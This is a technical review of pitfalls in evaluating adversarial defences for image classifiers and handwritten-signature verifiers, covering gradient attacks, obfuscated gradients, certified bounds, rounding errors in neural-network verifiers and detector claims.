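# Pitfalls in evaluating adversarial defences and robustness claims

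## Adversarial attacks, robustness claims and a verifier's two errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a well-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" instead of "panda" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), although a person sees no difference between the two versions.

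A defence is a change to a model, its training or its handling of inputs that is meant to stop adversarial attacks. Its designers usually support their claim that it works by attacking their own model and reporting how often the attacks fail, so the reported figure depends on the quality of the attacks as well as the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, judged that other researchers soon refute most published defences. Biometric systems, which check that people are who they claim to be, have the same problem. They can also make two kinds of error, accepting an impostor or rejecting a genuine user, and a study whose attacks try to cause only one leaves the other untested.

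### Threat models

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The threat model usually allows only altered inputs x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, d is a distance measure and ε is the perturbation budget. Three distances are common for images. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. None matches human perception exactly. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets a highly limited picture of real threats, but defend their use because a model that fails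 within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with more freedom.

A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it and use them on the original, because adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were made for. Carlini and colleagues also insist that the attacker be assumed to know how the defence works, even in a black-box setting. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, allowing the key to be secret but assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm.

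### The attack as an optimisation

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to make a loss L small, where L measures how badly the model's answer for x fits the correct label y. An attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input to make the same loss large:

maximise L(θ, x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Solving this exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so attacks approximate the solution, mostly by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

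**FGM**, the fast gradient method, takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues' L∞ version is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), so each pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) uses the version for an L2 budget, where the step is ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a single step is enough. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by ε · m · n. With 100,000 pixel values and ε = 0.007, the shift is 700 times the average weight, even though nobody can see the changes to the image. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGM gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

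**PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it projects the result back inside the budget:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, y))),

where Π is the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also allowed that isolated, much worse points might exist where gradient methods do not find them.

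**C&W**, named after Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ).

Here δ is the change, and g is a function that is zero or negative only when the model answers t. Carlini and Wagner settled on a g that subtracts the score for t from the highest score among the other labels, using Z, the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The constant c balances the two terms. They search for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. A change of variable, x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1), keeps every pixel in its legal range without clipping. The result is a distance, which an evaluator can compare with a budget.

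The same mathematics yields the most prominent defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change fools the model on it, but training only has an approximation to that maximum. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGM examples and cut one network's error on FGM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same attack they used in training, so the result is little evidence of robustness to a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reported more than 89% accuracy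 on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks in their own test suite. They then published the models and invited others to break them.

### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Its complement, roughly, is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the attack turned into errors. (The two add up to 100% only if the evaluator attacks every test input and the model got them all right to begin with.)

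A defence's designers want to know its accuracy against the best attack the threat model permits, but they can only measure its accuracy against the attacks they ran. If an attack breaks 300 of 1,000 test images, true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is at most 70%. If a second attack breaks 250, including 100 that survived the first, the upper bound drops to 60%. Further attacks can lower this bound but not raise it, provided an attack counts as a success only when its x′ lies within the budget. An x′ outside the budget may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the designers' claim.

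A model is robust on an input only if no permitted change to that input alters its answer. One working x′ therefore disproves a robustness claim, but a failed search does not prove one, because the search may have missed an x′ that exists. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. Even without mistakes, the choice of method matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the function g and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, and the worst was the one earlier papers had most often recommended. Some defences also cause gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist.

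Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker would search for it.

Defensive distillation shows how much an evaluation can overstate robustness. This defence trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks later succeeded on 100% of the images against the same kind of network. A proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but proofs are much harder to obtain. Without a proof, the most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works.

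### Signature verification and its threshold

A classifier chooses among labels, while a verifier decides only whether a sample comes from the person it is supposed to come from. Handwritten signatures are a good example to learn from, and verifying them matters in practice. *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (de Moura, Sabourin and Cruz, 2026) points to postal voting, in which officials check signatures before they count ballots; US states reported 46,846,449 counted mail ballots in 2024. Like most of the work below, the paper studies *offline* verification, which uses only the finished image and not the movement of the pen.

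At enrolment, a person supplies some genuine signatures, which the system stores as references or trains on. Hafemann and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each user, on five of that user's signatures and five from every other user. Other systems use a single classifier for everyone, which is easier to maintain but tends to be less accurate. The verifier gives each new signature a score s for how well it fits the claimed person, and accepts it if s exceeds a decision threshold τ. Some verifiers instead compute a distance and accept the signature if the distance is small enough, which is equivalent to using the negative distance as s.

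The threshold is needed because nobody signs identically twice. Signatures vary widely within one person and drift with time, as de Moura, Cruz and Sabourin (2024), in *Offline Handwritten Signature Verification Using a Stream-Based Approach*, stress. Any τ therefore produces two kinds of error:

- False acceptance: the verifier accepts a forgery. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of forgeries with s above τ.
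- False rejection: the verifier rejects a genuine signature. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine signatures with s at or below τ.

Raising τ lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers often summarise the trade-off by the equal error rate (EER), the value at which the two rates are equal. In 2026, de Moura and colleagues reported EERs from 1.29% to 9.63% across three datasets and several feature extraction methods. Even with a 1% false rejection rate, a verifier would reject about 468,000 genuine signatures if it checked as many as there were mail ballots in 2024.

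An EER also depends on which forgeries go into the test. A random forgery is another person's genuine signature offered as the target's. A skilled forgery is a deliberate imitation of the target's signature, and is much harder to detect. Skilled forgeries are scarce, so designers commonly train on random ones. A low error rate on random forgeries is weak evidence that a verifier will catch a practised forger, and the error rate on either kind doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who alters the pixels.

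### Who wants which error

Someone who alters the pixels can push the score either way. Hafemann and colleagues describe an impostor who wants a false acceptance and can add a perturbation to either a skilled forgery or a random forgery. A random forgery is somebody else's real signature, so a clerk without a reference to compare it with would see nothing wrong.

False rejection can benefit an attacker who wants to lock a legitimate user out, or a signer who writes a real signature and means to deny it later. In the second case, a payee accepts a cheque in good faith, and the bank's system then refuses it as a forgery. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, make a similar distinction for security systems in general, between integrity violations, where something malicious gets in, and availability violations, where legitimate users cannot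 get in.

A model can trivially pass a test for one type of error by ignoring the other. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every input positive. No attack can make it produce a false negative, but it is useless. Similarly, a signature verifier that accepts every signature has perfect robust accuracy against attempts to cause false rejection.

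Changing the threshold τ can produce less extreme versions of this problem. To get a genuine signature with score s rejected, an attacker must lower the score by at least s − τ. To get a forgery accepted, the attacker must raise its score by more than τ − s. Raising τ by 0.1 therefore increases the change needed for a forgery by 0.1 and reduces the change needed for a genuine signature by the same amount. A designer who reports only attacks by impostors can improve the result this way without improving the model. Results for one attack also cannot substitute for results for the other, since Hafemann and colleagues found false rejections much easier to cause.

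### Conflicting names for the two errors

Papers use conflicting names for these errors. Hafemann and colleagues call an attack that gets a genuine signature rejected Type I, and one that gets a forgery accepted Type II. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), whose taxonomy later surveys adopted, uses Type I for a false positive attack, in which the model classifies a negative sample as positive. If "positive" means "genuine", that is an accepted forgery, so the two labels are reversed.

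Both usages follow from statistics, where a Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The error is a false rejection if the null hypothesis is "this signature is genuine", and a false acceptance if it is "this signature is not the claimed person's".

"False positive" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a forgery that the verifier accepts. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022), which takes intrusion detection as its example, uses it for an alarm over harmless activity, the equivalent of rejecting a genuine signature. Tang and colleagues give Type I and Type II another meaning. Their Type II attack is the usual small change that alters the model's answer. Their Type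 I attack is a large change that should alter the answer but doesn't, such as turning a handwritten 3 into an 8 that the classifier still reads as a 3.

| Source | Genuine or legitimate sample rejected | Forgery or impostor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hafemann and colleagues | Type I | Type II |
| Yuan and colleagues, with "genuine" as positive | Type II, false negative | Type I, false positive |
| Guo and colleagues | True Negative attack | False Positive attack |
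| Pauling and colleagues, intrusion detection | False positive | False negative |
| Tang and colleagues, with "genuine" as positive | Type II, by a small change | Type I, by a large change |

From here on, a **false-acceptance attack** gets a forgery or an impostor accepted as genuine, and a **false-rejection attack** gets a genuine sample rejected. This report uses these names even where a cited paper uses others, because they describe the verifier's decision and don't depend on which hypothesis is the null or which class is positive.

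## What theory shows about failed attacks and provable bounds

An attack can fail on an input even though adversarial examples for it exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to give wrong answers at 260 chosen points, each inside the perturbation budget around an ordinary input. They then ran PGD with 5,000 steps from 1,000 random starting points, followed by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks found no adversarial example for 206 of the 260 inputs, so an evaluator who did not know about the chosen points would have counted those inputs as robust.

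The networks took at most 75 input values, so the search space was tiny compared with an image classifier's. The misclassified inputs were hard to find because they occupied very small regions. In one network, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, the planted points lay on average 0.0007 from the nearest correctly classified input.

Zhou and colleagues hid these points on purpose. A defence can also hide adversarial examples from PGD, usually without its designers intending it. Each PGD step relies on the assumptions that the gradient exists, that it still points towards higher loss a full step away, and that a higher loss brings the input closer to a wrong answer. Published defences have violated all three.

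### Obfuscated gradients and how attackers get round them

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they studied defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, found three kinds of obfuscated gradient, and developed a way to overcome each.

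*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 before classifying the image. Values of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0.5, so the measured slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 0.37 becomes 0.25, so lowering a pixel from 0.40 to 0.37, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, changes the value the classifier receives by 0.25.

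Many defences of this kind put a preprocessing function g in front of an ordinary classifier f, and keep g(x) close to x so that the classifier still works. In the rounding example, the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input climbs from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1 even though its local slope is 0. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) exploits this. The attacker runs the defended model normally in the forward direction, computing g(x) and then f(g(x)). When computing the gradient, the attacker treats g as if it returned its input unchanged:

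∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂).

BPDA also works on a non-differentiable layer in the middle of a network, if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker should use this substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another, because they were no longer attacking the real model. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, since each gradient is slightly wrong.

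Numerical instability can also shatter gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that passed its outputs y through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this changes nothing, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Removing the operation was enough to break the defence.

*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly transform the input or randomise the network. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw learns the slope for that draw, but the model will make a new draw when it classifies the finished adversarial example. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average instead. If t is a random transformation, then

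∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

so the attacker makes n draws at each step and averages their gradients. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of n. With 100 draws the estimate is ten times as precise as with one, and each step costs 100 times as much.

Randomness can also make a model vulnerable without any perturbation. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same ordinary test images to a randomised classifier, it misclassified them 5–10% of the time. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who submits an image 50 times has a 92% chance of causing at least one error. A robustness claim for a randomised model therefore needs to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

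*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from defences that process an input repeatedly, for instance by running an optimisation loop before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to about 14,000, and neither gives PGD a usable direction. The attacker can get around this with a change of variable. This requires a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then sets x = h(z) and searches over z. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the gradient can be computed without going through the loop. For example, if the loop moves each input towards the images that a generative model can produce, h can be a function that produces only such images. The search still has to find a point h(z) within the perturbation budget.

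Diffusion purification adds random noise to an input, then uses a generative model to remove the noise, and ideally the adversarial change, through a long chain of computation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources, lists a 2025 finding that the robustness of such defences collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and draws enough random samples.

A gradient can also be correct but useful only over a very short distance. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss stays flat for a short stretch and then jumps. Its designers chose this behaviour to defeat gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope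 over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher robust accuracy, so adding the defence had made the model weaker.

### How large logits switch off the loss

Some models defeat PGD only because their scores are large. A model's logits z are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities by pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient is

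∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 does not change which one is largest, so the model's predictions and true robust accuracy stay the same. But p_y, the softmax probability of the correct class, moves closer to 1 on every input the model classifies correctly.

With two classes, only the margin matters, meaning the difference between the correct logit and the other one. The probability left for the wrong class is 1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(margin)). In exact arithmetic, both terms of the gradient have a weight of this size. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the two weights disappear at different margins:

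| Margin | 1 − p_y | Weight on the correct class's gradient | Weight on the wrong class's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (20 divided by 10) | 0.119 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 11 (110 divided by 10) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. Once the margin passes about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so p_y − 1 becomes 0 and so does the first term. The second term stays nonzero at larger margins, because 32-bit numbers can represent values close to 0 much more finely than values close to 1. It becomes 0 at a margin of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero.

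PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weight of 10⁻⁹ has the same effect as a weight of 1. At a margin of 20, PGD therefore still moves, but its steps are chosen only to raise the wrong class's score, without regard to the correct class's score. At a margin of 110, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the loss fixes both cases.

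Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, evaluated a published CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 test images and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero and that 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, with no other change, gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

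An attacker can avoid the exponentials by using the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the *difference-of-logits-ratio* (DLR) loss, which doesn't:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the logits are 20, 0 and −5 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing the logits by 10 gives −2/2.5, which is also −0.8, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right, and is positive only when the model is wrong. In Croce and Hein's tests on models trained for L∞ robustness, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

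The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The attacker can instead raise or lower the verifier's raw score s directly, without converting it to probabilities.

### When maximising the loss does not fool the model

Even a perfect optimiser can miss an attack if it maximises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values mean stronger attacks. Cross-entropy can violate this when there are more than two classes. Suppose one allowed change to an input gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45, one wrong class 0.55, and the other wrong class 0. The first has a cross-entropy of 1.08 and the second 0.80, so maximising cross-entropy selects the first, even though only the second makes the model answer wrongly. The margin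 loss doesn't have this problem, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest probability.

Detectors create a more serious mismatch. A detector is a classifier that can also refuse to answer when an input looks adversarial, so an attacker has to get a wrong answer without triggering a refusal. Tramèr and colleagues worked through one called *The Odds are Odd*, which compares a model's logits with and without random noise δ. For the predicted class y and every other class i, it adds up two quantities:

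- s₁ = the average of z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)_y, which is large if noise often changes the answer;
- s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ, which is large if the model is very confident without noise.

The detector rejects an input if s₁ + s₂ is too high for any class i. PGD maximises the loss, so it produces wrong answers with unusually high confidence, which makes s₂ large. C&W looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples sit near the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer and s₁ is large. The detector therefore catches both attacks. Its designers also tried PGD with EOT, which lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ too high. Running the attack for longer would not have helped, since a higher loss means more confidence and a higher s₂.

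Tramèr and colleagues used a different objective, picking an ordinary image from another class and searching for a small change to the input that made its logits match that image's. The designers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of its examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they added EOT to average over the noise, the detector caught none, although EOT had not helped with the earlier objective.

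### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss is the right objective for an attack, but its gradient can still mislead the attack. The gradient has two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied cases where the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

In the simplest example, an input has a single value, x = 0, which the attacker can move anywhere between −2 and +2. The model answers wrongly at −2 and correctly at +2. The attack's objective has two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. At the starting point, their slopes are −1 and +3. The total is +2, so the attack moves right and ends at +2, where it fails. Following the first part alone would have moved the input to −2, where the attack succeeds.

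Ma and colleagues' attack targets one part of the margin loss at a time for the first 20 steps, switching parts between restarts, and uses the full loss for the remaining 80. They tested it on 17 published CIFAR-10 defences with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On 6 of them, robust accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower under the new attack than under the strongest of four existing attacks. The gap from plain PGD was sometimes far larger. On the Adv-Interp defence, robust accuracy was 73.1% under PGD and 45.1% under the new attack.

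One cause is label smoothing, which trains the model to give some probability to every class instead of all of it to the correct one. Three of the six defences used it. Ma and colleagues found that PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended model to 0%. With label smoothing, accuracy under PGD was 10.9%, but their own attack still reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under their attack was 44.7% without smoothing and 44.5% with it. The apparent gain of almost 6 points was therefore a measurement error.

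These results are a strong reason not to rely on a single attack, but weaker evidence against a good set of attacks. Ma and colleagues also put their attack into a set of four and compared the set with AutoAttack. The largest improvement on any of the 17 models was 0.4 points.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists for an input within the budget. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If attacks break 400 of 1,000 test images and proofs cover 350, true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, because the other 250 images are undecided.

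Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers, and are unrelated to the verifiers that check signatures. *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), gives the standard definitions. A verifier is *sound* if everything it claims to have proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Certified accuracy is a valid lower bound only if the verifier is sound. An incomplete verifier only makes that bound lower than it could be. A search for adversarial examples, used as a test of robustness, is complete but not sound.

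One way to get a certificate is to bound how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin between the correct class and another class can fall by at most L for each unit of L2 distance. Then no change of length ε can close a margin larger than L · ε. With a margin of 3 and L = 8, a change of length 0.3 could lower the margin by at most 2.4, so the input is certified at that distance. A change of length 0.4 could lower it by up to 3.2, so the check fails. There may still be no adversarial example at that distance, because L is a worst case over all inputs and the margin near this one may change more slowly.

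Another approach, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer can produce over all permitted inputs. If the ranges are too wide to show whether the prediction can change, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. Complete verification can become extremely slow as networks grow, and certified accuracy is far below the best accuracy measured under attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, lists 39% certified accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model with an L∞ budget of 4/255, when the best accuracy under attack for any model was about 79%. These figures come from different models, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of a single model.

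A certificate covers only its stated distance measure and budget. One standard CIFAR-10 certificate uses an L2 budget of 0.141. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each of them by 1/255, the smallest possible step, gives an L2 distance of √3072 / 255, or about 0.217, which exceeds that budget. The certificate also gives no guarantee against rotations or stickers placed on an object.

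For a signature verifier, a certificate on a genuine signature rules out false rejections within the budget, and a certificate on a forgery rules out false acceptances. Neither covers a better forgery, because that would be a new image rather than a small change to one in the test set.

### Why some certificates are wrong

The guarantee also depends on the proof describing the program that runs. Most verifiers model a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 can't be represented and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The result can also change with the order of operations, which can depend on the hardware, the software library, and how many inputs are processed at once.

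Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden switches. One classified handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Others changed their behaviour with the order in which the computer added numbers. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images, and every configuration missed both the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches. Some verifiers account for rounding when they calculate their bounds, but the bounds still apply to the ideal network, not to every version that somebody might run.

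Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses the margin rule above, computes in exact fractions, and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. On three ordinary image models, Murray found false certificates only for budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter, and none at the standard budgets.

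Murray then altered the models by adding a constant of a million or more to every output of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes anything. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so subtracting the constant does not restore the finer detail lost when it was added. The altered digit classifier's accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a permitted image that the model classified differently. The same happened for 204 certified images (2.5%) with a clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) with a CIFAR-10 classifier. These counts are minimums, because the search could have missed others.

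Murray's remedy is to require the margin to exceed L · ε plus a bound on how far rounding could move the outputs for any permitted input. The new check rejected every certificate Murray had refuted and had little effect on certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The computer-checked proofs cover the method but not the program Murray ran, which is a separate implementation.

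Earlier researchers found similar failures without altering a model's weights. When the attacker could also exploit rounding in the distance calculation, the attacks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) succeeded inside the certified radius on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers and 15% against a digit classifier. With the true distance, the success rates were lower but not zero. Rounding also affects randomised smoothing, which certifies a model by classifying many noisy copies of an input. The proof assumes perfectly random real-valued noise, which a computer can only approximate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) proposes a modified procedure that accounts for the rounding.

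Ordinary programming mistakes in verifiers are a more immediate concern, since they can affect people who trust their own model. Zhou and colleagues built their planted networks to expose such mistakes. Any proof a verifier reports for one of the 206 hidden cases must be false. Of the four well-known verifiers they tested, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs. The first two shared a software package that assumed the averaging windows in a certain type of layer never overlap. The windows did overlap in the planted networks, and the package gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, and its 2024 version made none on the networks it could handle.

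An annual competition for verifiers shows how such errors can escape notice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. But nobody knows the right answer to every problem in advance, so when tools disagree, the one claiming that the property fails must produce a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points. In 2023, Marabou claimed to have proved every case in one set of problems, and no competitor could refute any of them. The organisers later found that a fault involving an external solver had made the results unreliable.

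The 2026 rules also changed how the competition treats rounding. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, because allowing a small tolerance could turn a true property into a false one. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software used to run the network.

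### What a robust detector would imply

Theory can also cast doubt on a claim before anyone has found an attack. Detectors seem to have an easier task than classifiers because they may refuse suspicious inputs. A detector is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2.

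Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier first runs the detector and returns its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

Suppose an attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search will find at least one input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust up to distance ε from x, so any label it gives there is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

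The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network. But the construction needs no more training data than the original detector, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. An extremely robust classifier would therefore be surprising even if it were slow.

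Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, comparing each claim at ε with the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector with an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added them up to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. A detector with 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks would have at least 56% robust accuracy, while the comparable figure for the best classifier was 10%. Most of the papers had tested a fixed set of attacks that took no account of the detector.

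A second proof shows that, conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a slow detector robust at ε. The certified results available in 2021 fit this relationship closely. The certified classifier with 39% accuracy at 4/255 corresponds to a detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best certified detector had 37%. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The argument doesn't prove that a detector's claim is false, since slow computation might help more than Tramèr expects. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial sticker's size does not. And it counts every refusal of an altered input as a success for the defence. For a signature verifier, that makes sense if the attacker wants a forgery accepted, but not if the attacker wants a genuine signature rejected, because the detector's refusal achieves that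 goal.

A detector can pass this test and still be useless. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, because it implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% the best classifier had achieved. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

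## Published defences attacked a second time

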